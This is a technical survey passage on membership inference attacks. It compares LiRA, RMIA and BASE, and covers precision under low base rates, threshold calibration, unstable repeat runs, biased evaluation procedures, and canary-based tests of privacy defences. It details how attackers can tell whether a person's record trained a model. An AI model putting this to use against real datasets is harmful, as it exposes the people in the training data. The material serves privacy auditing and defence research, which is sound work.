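The standard of ten expected false positives is arbitrary, and even then the actual count could easily be seven or thirteen by chance. But the table shows why the right FPR to report depends on the size of the test set. A hospital that can hold back only 2,000 patient records can measure the TPR at an FPR of 1%, where it would expect 20 false positives, but at 0.1% it would expect two, which is too few by this standard.

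Some papers report the TPR at an FPR of zero, which is the fraction of members that score above every non-member. This figure depends on the number of non-members in the test, because each added one could score high enough to raise the threshold. Two TPRs at zero FPR are therefore comparable only if the tests used the same number of non-members. The same is true at any FPR smaller than one divided by the number of non-members.

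### RMIA

Training hundreds of shadow models is impractical for a large target model. LiRA does badly with only a few because a handful of values is not enough to estimate the variance of a normal distribution. Carlini and colleagues partly fixed this by using one variance for all records while keeping a separate mean for each. With this change, the attack did nearly as well with 16 shadow models as their best attack. With 1,024 models, the change lowered the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% from 8.4% to 7.9%.

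Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri (2023), in *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks*, designed the robust membership inference attack (RMIA) for small budgets. Its shadow models supply only an average for each record, and the attacker judges that record by comparing it with many others. The procedure is:

1. The attacker divides the target model's probability for the correct label by the average probability that the shadow models give it.
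2. The attacker calculates the same ratio for a large set of comparison records, drawn from the population, that are not in the target model's training data.
3. The score is the share of comparison records whose ratio the tested record's ratio exceeds by a factor of at least γ, where γ is 1 or slightly more.
4. The attacker flags the record if the score reaches a threshold β.

For the unusual photograph in the worked example, the IN models give an average probability of about 0.97 and the OUT models give 0.50, so the overall average is about 0.73. The target model's probability of 0.98 is 1.3 times that average. For the ordinary photograph, the ratio is 1.00. If 999 of 1,000 comparison records have ratios below 1.3, the unusual photograph scores 0.999.

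When γ is 1, the score is the record's rank among known non-members, and the expected FPR is 1 − β. An attacker who wants an FPR of 0.1% can set β to 0.999 without looking at the target model's members.

RMIA also has an offline version, in which the attacker has only OUT models and uses their average to estimate the IN average. If the OUT average is q, the estimated IN average is aq + (1 − a), where a is a number between 0 and 1 that the attacker picks in advance. For example, if a is 0.3 and q is 0.6, the estimated IN average is 0.88 and the overall average is 0.74.

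Zarifzadeh and colleagues compared the attacks on ten CIFAR-10 models. The figures are TPRs at an FPR of 0.01%.

| Shadow models | LiRA, offline | LiRA, full | RMIA, offline | RMIA, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48% | – | 1.19% | – |
| 2 | 0.67% | 0.76% | 1.71% | – |
| 4 | 0.97% | 1.38% | 2.91% | – |
| 127 | 1.37% | – | 4.18% | – |
| 254 | – | 3.39% | – | 4.31% |

RMIA clearly leads with up to four reference models, but its lead is much less certain with 254. On CIFAR-100, full RMIA reached 11.35% and full LiRA 10.85%, a difference well within the variation between target models, and LiRA had the slightly higher AUC. Each target model also had only about 25,000 non-members, so each TPR was measured at a threshold that allowed only two or three false positives. The offline LiRA figures are also in dispute, because Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran the published LiRA code and got much weaker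 results than Carlini and colleagues had reported.

RMIA had a larger advantage in their other tests. When the non-members came from a different image collection, offline LiRA did little better than guessing, while RMIA still worked. An attacker searching through generated text faces a similar problem, because most of the candidates will be unlike the training data.

### Which attack is stronger at which budget

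Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly agree that LiRA is stronger than RMIA when the tester can train many shadow models, including models trained on the records under test. They disagree about how many LiRA needs to overtake RMIA. The most detailed comparison is *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025), which tested both attacks on a language model with 140 million weights, trained on 7 million documents. With four shadow models, RMIA had an AUC of 0.643 and LiRA 0.594. RMIA's AUC was higher up to about 16 models, where the two were nearly level. With 64 models, LiRA had 0.678 and RMIA 0.658.

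LiRA also did better than RMIA with only one or two models, the opposite of what Zarifzadeh and colleagues found on images. RMIA's advantage with so few models may therefore not carry over from image classifiers to language models.

Hayes and colleagues found another limitation of RMIA at low FPRs. Its score is a share of the comparison records, so with 10,000 of them it can take only about 10,000 values, and many records tie for the top score. To reach a given FPR, the attacker needs roughly 1/FPR comparison records, which is 100,000 for an FPR of 0.001%. More comparison records helped RMIA on a smaller language model, but LiRA with 128 shadow models stayed ahead at low FPRs. In the offline setting, with 64 OUT models, RMIA was ahead on both the AUC and the TPR at low FPRs.

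*Empirical Comparison of Membership Inference Attacks in Deep Transfer Learning* (Bai, Pradhan and colleagues, 2025) tested image classifiers trained first on a large general dataset and then on a small specific one. LiRA was the strongest attack in most experiments. RMIA's results varied less with the number of shadow models but never exceeded LiRA's, and both attacks levelled off at about 64 shadow models. Jebreel and colleagues take a similar view from the literature, that newer attacks do better with limited resources but do not beat LiRA once the attacker has more than 128 shadow models.

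The evidence for small budgets is less consistent. With three shadow models on CIFAR-10, *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which describes a software toolkit for privacy audits, reports an AUC of 0.567 for RMIA and 0.530 for offline LiRA. In Chen and colleagues' tests at an FPR of 0.1%, RMIA identified 9.4% of members on CIFAR-100 and LiRA 2.5%, but on CIFAR-10 RMIA identified none and LiRA 1.4%. Ties at the top of RMIA's ranking could produce this result, because if more than 0.1% of non-members share the highest score, any threshold low enough to identify a member raises the FPR above 0.1%.

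Comparison records may also matter less than RMIA's design suggests. In *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025) derived an attack called BASE from the probability that a record was a member, given the model's loss on it. They proved that for one value of γ, BASE and the full version of RMIA rank records identically, so they have the same ROC curve. BASE needs far fewer queries. In their tests, it matched RMIA when the attacker had IN models and beat it when the attacker had only OUT models. Hayes and colleagues also found that RMIA's AUC barely changed when they dropped the comparison records and used the first ratio as the score.

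An attacker with more knowledge can outperform all of these attacks in some settings. Bai and colleagues tested a white-box attack that requires the target model's weights and every training record except the one being tested. It clearly outperformed LiRA on models trained on many images of tissue samples. Access to the weights alone may not be enough, since Carlini and colleagues found that adding gradient information to LiRA raised its AUC but not its TPR at low FPRs.

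A tester who can train 64 or more shadow models, with each record in half of them, should run LiRA. With 4 to 16 shadow models, or with OUT models only, RMIA or BASE is the better first choice. Training the shadow models takes most of the compute, and LiRA and RMIA can use the same ones, so running both attacks adds little compute.

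## When a positive result can be trusted: base rates, thresholds and repeat runs

An attack's precision depends on its TPR, its FPR and the base rate, which is the share of members among the records the attacker might test. The membership game sets the base rate at 50%, but in most real situations it is far lower.

### Precision and the base rate

Let p be the base rate. Of all the records the attacker tests, a share p are members, and the attack flags a fraction TPR of them. The other 1 − p are non-members, and the attack wrongly flags a fraction FPR of those. Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags, which is Bayes' rule:

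$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}}$$

Take LiRA's result on CIFAR-10, a TPR of 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1%, and suppose the attacker tests a million records.

| Base rate | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 42,000 | 500 | 99% |
| 10% | 8,400 | 900 | 90% |
| 1% | 840 | 990 | 46% |
| 0.1% | 84 | 999 | 8% |

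The model and the attack are the same in every row. Only the pool of candidates changes.

The formula is easier to use in the form of odds:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{FPR}}$$

A flag multiplies the odds of membership by TPR/FPR, which is 84 here. For a precision of 95%, or odds of 19 to 1, that ratio must be at least 19 at a base rate of 50%, 171 at 10% and about 1,900 at 1%. An FPR of 0.1% is therefore often too high. LiRA's TPR of 2.2% at an FPR of 0.001% gives a ratio of 2,200, which would be enough at a base rate of 1%, but that estimate is based on two or three false positives.

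The same arithmetic applies to a single record. The unusual photograph in the worked example had a likelihood ratio of 43, which meant a 98% chance of membership in the coin-flip game. If only 1% of the attacker's candidates were members, the chance would be 30%.

### Which figures to report

Carlini and colleagues avoid precision because the base rate is often unknown. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues had already argued for reporting precision together with membership advantage in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020). They replaced the fair coin in the membership game with one that comes up "member" with probability p, and argued that advantage misleads when p is small. In their example, the members are patients whom a hospital admitted during an epidemic and the non-members are everyone else in the city, so a base rate of one half would be unrealistic.

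In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) recalculate precision at a base rate of 10%, which they consider generous to the attacker. They count an attack as reliable only if at least 95% of its flags are correct at that base rate.

TPR and FPR are still worth reporting, even though the critics are right about what an attacker can conclude. Anyone with the two rates can work out the precision for any base rate, but a precision figure alone does not carry over to a different base rate. The base rate also depends on what the attacker already knows. Suppose a hospital admitted 2,000 people in a city of 500,000. For an attacker who tests residents at random, the base rate is 0.4%, and a flag from the attack above would be right about 25% of the time. For an attacker who knows that a neighbour visited the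 hospital that month, the base rate might be 20%, and the flag would be right about 95% of the time. It makes sense to publish both rates, along with the precision at several plausible base rates.

The conversion assumes that the FPR stays the same when the pool changes. If the evaluation used non-members who resemble the hospital's patients but the attacker tests the whole city, the real FPR could be higher or lower than the measured one.

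### LiRA against better-trained models

Precision also falls when the TPR falls, and the TPR depends on how the developer trained the model. Jebreel and Sánchez, who re-examined LiRA, tested this on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a set of about 52,000 photographs of German traffic signs, and Purchase-100, a table of 197,324 shopping records. They trained 256 models for each combination of dataset and training recipe. Each model was the target once, with the others as shadow models, so the results are averages over 256 targets.

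The comparison covers three training recipes. The first copies the original LiRA experiments. The second adds stronger measures against overfitting, such as dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and more varied image augmentation. The third keeps those measures but starts from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large general image collection, and trains it for only a few more passes over the data. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%, where guessing would score 0.1%, for the standard attack and the version that uses one variance for all records.

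| Data and training recipe | Test accuracy | LiRA | LiRA, one variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | 93.6% | 10.3% | 9.1% |
| CIFAR-10, less overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 97.0% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| CIFAR-100, original | 69.3% | 15.8% | 11.3% |
| CIFAR-100, less overfitting | 68.2% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 83.6% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Traffic signs, original | 98.7% | 0.27% | 0.32% |
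| Traffic signs, pretrained | 98.9% | 0.11% | 0.23% |
| Purchases, original | 94.9% | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| Purchases, less overfitting | 93.2% | 0.83% | 0.79% |

Better training cut the attack's success severalfold and usually lowered accuracy only slightly, though the shopping model lost 1.7 points. Pretraining raised accuracy in every experiment that used it.

Some of the headline reductions overstate the drop an attacker would see. At an FPR of 0.001%, the second recipe cut the standard attack's true positive rate on CIFAR-10 sixteenfold, from 3.96% to 0.25%. The version that uses one variance for all records still identified 0.69% of members, so an attacker who switched to it would see only about a sixfold drop. The standard attack estimates a separate variance for each record, which seems to become unreliable once models generalise well.

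The difference between the recipes did not show in accuracy. The original CIFAR-10 models were only 6 points more accurate on training images than on new ones, but their average loss on new images was 71 times their loss on training images. The second recipe reduced that ratio to 1.9. Across 41 configurations, the loss ratio had a rank correlation of 0.78 with LiRA's TPR, so a developer can use it as an easily computed warning sign. It can't replace measuring the leakage, because the shopping models had a lower ratio than the pretrained CIFAR-100 models (1.7 against 1.8) and leaked about twice as much.

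### Where the threshold comes from

The tester set the threshold for the TPRs in that table using the true membership labels, which an outside attacker lacks. Most published results use thresholds set this way.

At very low FPRs, this practice makes precision meaningless. A CIFAR test at an FPR of 0.001% allows less than one false positive, so the threshold must be above every non-member's score. The attack then has no false positives, and its measured precision is 100% at any base rate.

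Jebreel and Sánchez instead gave the attacker the median of the thresholds that would have been right for the other 255 models. The next table shows the resulting precision at a target FPR of 0.001%. Each cell gives the precision for a base rate of 10%, then for 1%.

| Data and attack | Original recipe | Less overfitting | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, LiRA | 99.5% / 94.7% | 90.9% / 66.5% | 70.8% / 49.1% |
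| CIFAR-10, one variance | 99.3% / 93.1% | 96.7% / 80.1% | 83.5% / 59.3% |
| CIFAR-100, LiRA | 99.5% / 95.2% | 93.7% / 70.4% | 89.5% / 64.6% |
| CIFAR-100, one variance | 98.7% / 88.9% | 90.7% / 65.7% | 92.6% / 68.4% |
| Traffic signs, LiRA | 71.8% / 59.1% | – | 32.5% / 26.2% |
| Traffic signs, one variance | 71.3% / 57.1% | – | 62.5% / 53.8% |
| Purchases, LiRA | 98.8% / 89.9% | 81.1% / 57.7% | – |
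| Purchases, one variance | 96.7% / 78.9% | 82.9% / 58.5% | – |

Individual targets vary widely around these averages. An FPR of 0.002%, typical of the better rows, means one false positive for every two CIFAR models. Many targets therefore have 100% precision while others have much lower precision, and the standard deviation is often 20 to 40 points.

An average FPR can also hide a serious failure on a single model. For CIFAR-10 models with less overfitting, standard LiRA had an average FPR of 0.033%, with a standard deviation of 0.466%. If one of the 256 models had an FPR of about 7%, it would produce both figures almost by itself. If an attacker pooled the flags from all 256 models at a base rate of 1%, only about 6% of the flags would be correct, not 66.5%. An attacker targeting just the model with the 7% FPR would probably notice the problem, because the attack would flag thousands of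 records instead of the usual few dozen.

Setting thresholds without the target's data makes little difference at an FPR of 0.1%, since poor calibration is mainly a problem at much lower FPRs. On the original CIFAR-10 models, the attacker's actual FPR averaged 0.101%, and precision at a base rate of 10% was 91.9%, compared with 92.0% when thresholds came from the target's own scores. Precision fell to 73% with less overfitting and to 37% with pretraining, almost entirely because the TPR was lower.

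An outsider who holds records that are certainly non-members, perhaps because they postdate the training, can also calibrate by scoring them on the target model and counting how many pass a given threshold. RMIA uses its comparison records in this way. Another attack trains a separate model on known non-members' scores to predict, for each record, the score that only a chosen share of non-members would exceed. When Chen and colleagues replaced ideal thresholds with ones that an attacker could set, LiRA's accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 74.2% to 67.5% and RMIA's from 75.3% to 74.3%, while the attack that predicts a threshold for each record stayed at 80.5%. But that attack's accuracy fell from 57.3% to 51.1% on a set of ImageNet photographs. Like RMIA, this kind of calibration needs a great many known non-members at very low FPRs.

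### Whether a second run flags the same records

Even a precise attack may flag different people each time it runs, because shadow models start from random weights and train on random subsets, so their scores vary. In *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined how much this changes the list of records an attack flags as members. The lists from two runs of the same attack with different random seeds overlapped only partly, as did the lists from different attacks at the same FPR. For six attacks, including LiRA, two runs agreed on fewer than 40% of the records that either one flagged at an FPR of 0.1%.

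The low-loss attack gave the same results in repeat runs because it has no random step. It can still wrongly flag the same easy non-members every time, so this consistency does not make it trustworthy.

Jebreel and Sánchez repeated their whole experiment on CIFAR-10 twelve times, changing only the random seeds. In each run, they counted a record as vulnerable if LiRA correctly flagged it in at least one of the 128 models that had trained on it. The figures below are for these vulnerable records.

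| Threshold aims for | On both lists, average pair of runs | On either list, average pair | On all 12 lists | On at least one of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR of 0.001% | 954 | 2,142 | 367 | 4,833 |
| FPR of 0.1% | 4,239 | 8,454 | 2,748 | 18,132 |

At the stricter threshold, only 7.6% of the records that appeared on any list appeared on all twelve. When the researchers added four more runs with changes to the training recipe or the network design, the share fell to 2.5%.

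The twelve-run figure makes the attack look worse than it is, because even a record that LiRA flagged in 90% of runs would have only a 28% chance of appearing on all twelve lists. The lists also include many borderline records, since one detection in 128 models is enough to be listed. A tester who repeated an audit once would see something closer to the agreement between two runs, which is about 50%. Even with records excluded if the attack had wrongly flagged them in a model not trained on them, requiring two to five detections raised agreement across twelve runs only from 1.9% to about 3%.

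Rankings were more consistent across runs than decisions based on a threshold. The researchers ranked records by the gap between their typical scores in models trained on them and in models not trained on them. The rank correlation between runs averaged 0.83, and two runs shared 330 of their top 500 records on average. About 90% of the records that were in the top 1% in only some runs were still in the top 6% in the others. Most disagreement between runs was therefore about which side of a cut-off a record fell on.

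Both groups conclude that one run is not enough. Jebreel and Sánchez argue that, because the lists are unstable, a developer cannot use a single run to choose a small set of records to protect. Wang and colleagues emphasise that a single run underestimates the risk, because a record that one attack misses may be exposed to another. Two attacks could each be 99% precise and still find different members. Wang and colleagues combined several attacks, each run several times, and on CIFAR-10 the combination found five times as many members at an FPR of 0.1% as the best single attack. Merging the lists also accumulates their false positives, so the tester has to measure the FPR of the combined attack.

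Repeat runs take a lot of computing time. Jebreel and Sánchez needed about 29 hours to train 256 shadow models on CIFAR-10, so twelve runs would take about two weeks on the same equipment. Their instability results also concern retraining, so they do not show that a person whose record stands out in one released model is safe because another training run would have hidden it.

### Two errors in the measurement itself

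The figures so far depend on the tester having measured the attack correctly. *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) identifies two errors in the usual procedure, both of which tend to exaggerate leakage.

The first comes from the data that the shadow models train on. In theory, each shadow model should train on a fresh sample from the population. In practice, a tester has one pool of N₊ records and draws N of them for each model, usually half. Two random halves of a pool have about half their records in common, so the models resemble one another more than they should. For a quantity that depends on a sample drawn without replacement, a standard result in sampling theory gives

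$$\text{observed variance} \approx \text{true variance} \times \left(1 - \frac{N}{N_+}\right)$$

With half the pool in each training set, the factor is 0.5. LiRA compares the gap between a record's average IN and OUT scores with how much those scores vary, so if the variance looks too small, the two groups look easier to separate. When both sets of scores follow bell curves, the AUC for a record is

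$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}} - \mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{in}} + \sigma^2_{\text{out}}}}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Suppose the gap between the means is 1 and both true variances are 1. The AUC is then 0.76. If the tester sees variances of 0.5, it comes out as 0.84. The effect on the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is larger, a rise from 1.8% to 4.7%.

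The simple correction divides each variance by 1 − N/N₊. The tester must also spread the target models' scores out from their averages by the matching amount, because the targets came from the same pool. This step uses the true membership labels, so it is part of the evaluation, not of a real attack.

The simple correction can be too large, because some of the variation between models comes from sources unrelated to the pool, such as random starting weights. A more careful version estimates the pool's contribution separately from the rest by training models with two different values of N/N₊.

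Jälkö and colleagues tested both corrections by varying the size of the pool while keeping the training set size fixed. They compared the results with a reference whose training sets came from the wider population. For classifiers of tissue images and of census-style records, the uncorrected AUC increasingly overstated leakage as N/N₊ grew. Both corrections brought it closer to the reference, although the simple one undershot on the census-style records when each training set took up a large part of the pool.

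Each training set contained half of the pool in both LiRA's original experiments and the re-examination by Jebreel and Sánchez, so this bias affects both sets of results. The inflated figure applies to an attacker who holds the same pool from which the developer drew the training data, but it overstates the success of an attacker who holds only similar data.

The second error comes from combining records. With 256 models, each record is a non-member in about 128, so the lowest non-zero FPR a tester can measure for it is about 0.8%. To study lower rates, testers pool the scores of every record on every model and apply one threshold. Jälkö and colleagues prove that the pooled FPR is the average of the individual records' FPRs, which can differ widely. For example, a pooled FPR of 0.1% could mean 1% for a tenth of the records and zero for the rest. Someone with a record in that tenth would face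 ten times the stated risk of a false accusation.

Offline LiRA avoids the problem because it measures each score against that record's own OUT distribution. The proposed correction does the same by subtracting the record's mean OUT score and dividing by the OUT standard deviation. Non-members' scores then follow the same normal distribution for every record, so one threshold gives every record the same FPR. If the IN and OUT variances differ, the corrected scores no longer give the strongest possible test, but the FPR stays correct as long as the OUT scores are roughly normal.

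Jälkö and colleagues used 4,096 shadow models to measure each record's TPR at an FPR of 1%, and compared the average with the estimates from plain and corrected pooling. Plain pooling overstated the average in every setting. Corrected pooling stayed close to the average with as few as 64 models and needed no extra training.

### Are membership attacks a weak threat?

Low base rates, poorly calibrated thresholds and unstable lists all weaken an outsider's claim to know that a particular person was a member. Jebreel and colleagues conclude in their review that membership attacks on classifiers are a weak threat, that defences such as differential privacy may therefore cost more accuracy than they are worth, and that regulators could consider relaxing the rules. They require an attack to meet five conditions:

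- The training data must allow a sensitive disclosure.
- The target model must not be overfitted, meaning that its accuracy on training data is at most 10 points higher than on new data.
- The model must be competitive, with accuracy within 5% of the best published result.
- Precision must be at least 95% at a base rate of 10%, with an FPR near zero.
- The attack must be affordable compared with training the target.

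They applied the last four conditions to 13 attacks, which researchers had tested on 61 combinations of attack and dataset. Of the 61, 16 met the precision condition. The original papers gave enough information to judge overfitting for 37 of them, and 7 of those 37 used a target model that was both competitive and not overfitted. Eight of the 13 attacks were too expensive by their standard. No attack met all four conditions.

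This count is a good criticism of how researchers have tested attacks but weaker evidence about the attacks themselves, because an experiment on an overfitted model does not show that the attack would fail on a better one. The LiRA re-examination, which shares three authors with the review, tested better models, and one of its results meets all four conditions except the one on cost. The shopping models trained with the original recipe were 99.7% accurate on training data and 94.9% on new data, and the review gives 90% as the best published accuracy for that dataset. With thresholds from shadow models, LiRA's precision on them was 98.8% at a base rate of 10%, and it found about one member in 200.

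The condition on computing depends on who is attacking. In the review, an attack counts as disproportionate if it takes as much computing as training the target. Training a small classifier may take minutes, and even 256 shadow models took little more than a day. The condition is much more convincing for a large model.

The first condition is the least convincing. Jebreel and colleagues argue that an attacker can infer a confidential attribute with certainty only if the data covers the whole population, in which case everyone already knows who the members are. But they accept that membership itself can be sensitive, as with the records of an addiction treatment programme, which cover only a small part of the population. Certainty is also a demanding standard. In the example with a 1% base rate and a TPR/FPR ratio of 84, a flag raises the probability of membership from 1% to 46%. The person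 could still deny being a member, but might not want an employer to know even that much. The review accepts that such inferences could give an attacker leads to investigate.

Chen and colleagues distinguish an attack mode, in which an outsider has no membership labels, from an audit mode, in which the tester has them and can use them to choose the best settings. An auditor wants to know how much the training revealed, so a low base rate does not change the answer, and the labels remove the need to estimate a threshold from shadow models. Assuming a strong attacker is also prudent, because a developer cannot recall a model once others have copied it, and later attackers may have better methods or more of the data.

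This reply justifies using strong attacks in an audit, but the audit's result is still not a forecast of what an outsider would achieve. A hospital that reports a TPR of 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1% has found real leakage. To tell a patient what that result means, the hospital would need to add a base rate and say who might plausibly hold the patient's full record.

The case for relaxing the rules goes beyond the evidence. The review covers only classifiers and leaves generative models, which can reproduce training records, to future work. The protection found in the re-examination of LiRA also depends on good training. Jebreel and Sánchez warn that it may fail when data is scarce, when some classes have few examples, when members differ systematically from non-members, or when the attacker can see inside the model. A hospital with a few hundred patients who have a rare disease could easily have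 too little data and too few examples of some classes.

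## Leakage of the most exposed records

Even the TPR at a low FPR is an average over members. A TPR of 4% could mean that every member has a 4% chance of exposure each time the developer trains the model, or that the same 4% of members are exposed every time and everyone else is safe.

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, argue that someone whose record leaks is unlikely to care whether the model also leaks 0.1% or 10% of the others. A tester can lower the attack's true-positive rate by adding records that the model protects well, but this does not protect the people whose records already leak.

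### Name and shame

Aerni and colleagues illustrate the problem with a procedure they call "name and shame", which outputs 1 if one fixed person's record is in the training data and 0 if it isn't. This is useless as a model, but anyone who sees the output knows for certain whether that person's record was included and learns nothing about anyone else.

Suppose a tester evaluates it on a dataset D, with a random half of the records as members. The target is a member in half of the runs. In those runs, an attacker who flags the target gets one extra correct answer among |D|/2 members, which adds 2/|D| to the TPR. Averaged over all runs, the gain is 1/|D|. For every other record the attacker can only guess, so

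$$\text{TPR} \le \text{FPR} + \frac{1}{|D|}$$

The TPR at an FPR of 0.1% is at most 0.102% with 50,000 records and at most 0.1001% with a million. The procedure looks safer as the dataset grows, although the target has no privacy at either size.

Differential privacy rules out name and shame because a DP guarantee must hold for every record. Aerni and colleagues similarly propose that empirical tests report the TPR at a low FPR for the most exposed record in the dataset. For name and shame, this TPR is 100% at an FPR of zero.

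### Error rates for a single record

Aerni and colleagues used 20,000 CIFAR-10 classifiers, each trained on a random half of the 50,000 images, to test whether ordinary training has a milder version of this problem. They ran LiRA with 64 of the classifiers as shadow models and attacked the other 19,936.

They first scored the attack in the usual way, with one threshold for all the images, and the average TPR was about 4% at an FPR of 0.1%. They then drew a separate ROC curve for each image. About half of the 19,936 models had trained on a given image. The image's TPR is the share of those models in which the attack detects it, and its FPR is the share of the other models in which the attack wrongly flags it. An FPR of 0.1% allows about ten false positives per image, enough for a reasonable estimate.

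The TPR was 99.9% for the most exposed image. It dropped to 63% when the researchers pooled the 500 most exposed images, 1% of the dataset.

### Canaries as stand-ins

Few testers can train 20,000 copies of a model. The number they need depends on how many records they test. With S models and C records, a test at a false positive rate of α needs S × C to be much larger than 1/α. The usual evaluation has a large C and can use a single model, but it measures average leakage across those records. Testing one record takes thousands of models because C is 1.

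Aerni and colleagues use 500 canaries and 64 models as a compromise. They add each canary to the training data of a random half of the models, and train every model on the other 49,500 images. Each model is the target once, with the other 63 as shadow models. This gives 32,000 guesses, half about non-members, so an FPR of 0.1% allows 16 false positives.

Pooling 500 canaries is also a form of averaging, so it works only if nearly all of them are as exposed as the worst real record. The 63% figure shows that the 500 most exposed real images don't meet this condition. Images with random wrong labels do, at least for ordinary training, where the attack's ROC curve on them closely matched the curve for the single most exposed image.

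Wrong labels work well for two reasons. A model that trained on a truck labelled "frog" tends to learn the wrong answer, while a model that didn't will confidently predict "truck", so membership makes a large difference to the output. The canaries also don't give each other away. If the tester used 500 pictures of boats on land, the model would learn that boats can be on land, and each picture would become less unusual. A model can't learn a general rule from random labels. (Auditors use canaries for a related purpose, to find a lower limit on ε.)

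The protocol also requires the tester to adapt both the attack and the canaries to the defence, and to compare the defence with a version of DP-SGD that is about as accurate. Aerni and colleagues examined five defences, none of which had been compared with a DP-SGD baseline with more than 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They built stronger baselines by using recent training techniques and very little noise. One baseline had an ε above 3,000 and another had an ε above 100 million, so their privacy guarantees are meaningless. The comparison is still fair, because the five defences have no guarantees.

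### Five defences under the stronger test

The defences work as follows.

- HAMP trains the model to be less confident, then replaces its confidence scores with random ones that keep the classes in the same order. Aerni and colleagues attacked it using only the predicted label, by checking which of 18 shifted and mirrored copies of an image the model got right.
- RelaxLoss stops the training loss from falling below a set level. When a batch's loss gets too low, training pushes it back up.
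- SELENA trains 25 models on overlapping parts of the data, then trains a final model to imitate them. For each record, the final model copies only those that never saw it.
- Data-free knowledge distillation (DFKD) trains one model on the private data and a second on synthetic images that the first has labelled. The second model never sees a real image.
- Self-supervised learning (SSL) first trains an encoder, a network that turns images into lists of numbers, without any labels. A simple classifier on top then learns the labels. Aerni and colleagues tested two versions, SimCLR and MoCo, and attacked the encoder directly.

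The table gives TPRs at an FPR of 0.1%. The original figures come from Aerni and colleagues' own run of standard LiRA on randomly chosen images, and the new ones come from the adapted attack on canaries.

| Defence | Test accuracy | Original TPR | New TPR | Canaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP | 88.0% | 2.1% | 28.5% | Wrong labels |
| RelaxLoss | 88.6% | 2.2% | 74.1% | Wrong labels |
| SELENA | 92.9% | 6.8% | 52.7% | Wrong labels, with a duplicate image |
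| DFKD | 91.8% | 1.3% | 72.2% | Wrong labels |
| SSL (SimCLR) | 88.1% | 5.8% | 40.6% | Images from ImageNet |
| SSL (MoCo) | 88.4% | 2.0% | 65.0% | Images from ImageNet |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 88.3% | 0.7% | 2.7% | Strongest of three types |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 91.1% | 2.2% | 9.5% | Strongest of three types |
| No defence | 94.1% | 13.4% | 100.0% | – |

The attack is standard LiRA in both columns for RelaxLoss, SELENA and DFKD, so the whole increase comes from testing different records. DFKD has the lowest original figure of the five defences but the second-highest new one. Its designers and others had argued that it was private partly because the synthetic images look nothing like the real ones.

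For MoCo, the adapted attack alone raised the TPR on ordinary images from 2.0% to 23.6%, and the canaries raised the TPR to 65.0%. These SSL figures assume the attacker can read the encoder's output. An attacker who sees only the final predictions does much worse. Against SimCLR, the adapted black-box attack found 7.1% of ordinary members, compared with 5.8% for standard LiRA.

SELENA shows why canaries have to suit the defence. Its designers proved that the first stage reveals nothing about a record to someone who queries only that record. But if a mislabelled image has a near-duplicate in the training data, the models trained on the mislabelled image pass its wrong label on through the duplicate. Wrong labels alone gave a TPR of 13.8%, and adding duplicates raised it to 52.7%, which is close to half because each duplicate was in the training data only half the time. When the duplicates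 were always included, the TPR was 99.7%.

The DP-SGD baselines leaked far less at similar accuracy. HAMP, the best of the five defenses, had a TPR about ten times that of the medium baseline. DP-SGD lost this advantage when the researchers pushed it to 91.8% accuracy, where its TPR rose to 63.2%. SELENA was more accurate than this version of DP-SGD and leaked less.

All of these tests used CIFAR-10, and each new TPR depends on the canaries and attack used to measure it. A better attack could raise any of these figures, so the table is stronger evidence that the five defences fail than of how they rank.

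### Which records are exposed

The most exposed CIFAR-10 images were mislabelled (people labelled "truck"), ambiguous (a bird on a car) or atypical (a boat on land, an aeroplane without wings). Dorseuil, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining*, worked out why for linear regression. They calculated how much lower the loss on a record is when the model has trained on it. With n records and p features, the expected gap is roughly

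$$\frac{2\,r^2 h}{n-p}$$

where r is the record's distance from the true regression line and h, its leverage, measures how unusual its features are. A mislabelled record has a large r and an atypical one has a large h. Because the two multiply, a record with four times the usual leverage and three times the usual error has a gap 36 times as wide. The gap also shrinks as the dataset grows.

Tobaben, Ito and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Dataset Properties on Membership Inference Vulnerability of Deep Transfer Learning*, measured the effect of dataset size on image classifiers. They took networks that others had already trained on a large general collection and retrained only the last layer on a smaller one. At a fixed FPR, the membership advantage followed a power law in S, the number of examples per class:

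$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \approx k\,S^{-\beta}$$

where k is a constant for the dataset. In a simplified model they proved that β is 0.5, so four times as many examples halve the advantage. The simplified classifier averages the examples in each class. Adding one record moves the average by an amount proportional to 1/S, while the random variation between training sets is proportional to 1/√S. The signal relative to the noise therefore falls as 1/√S.

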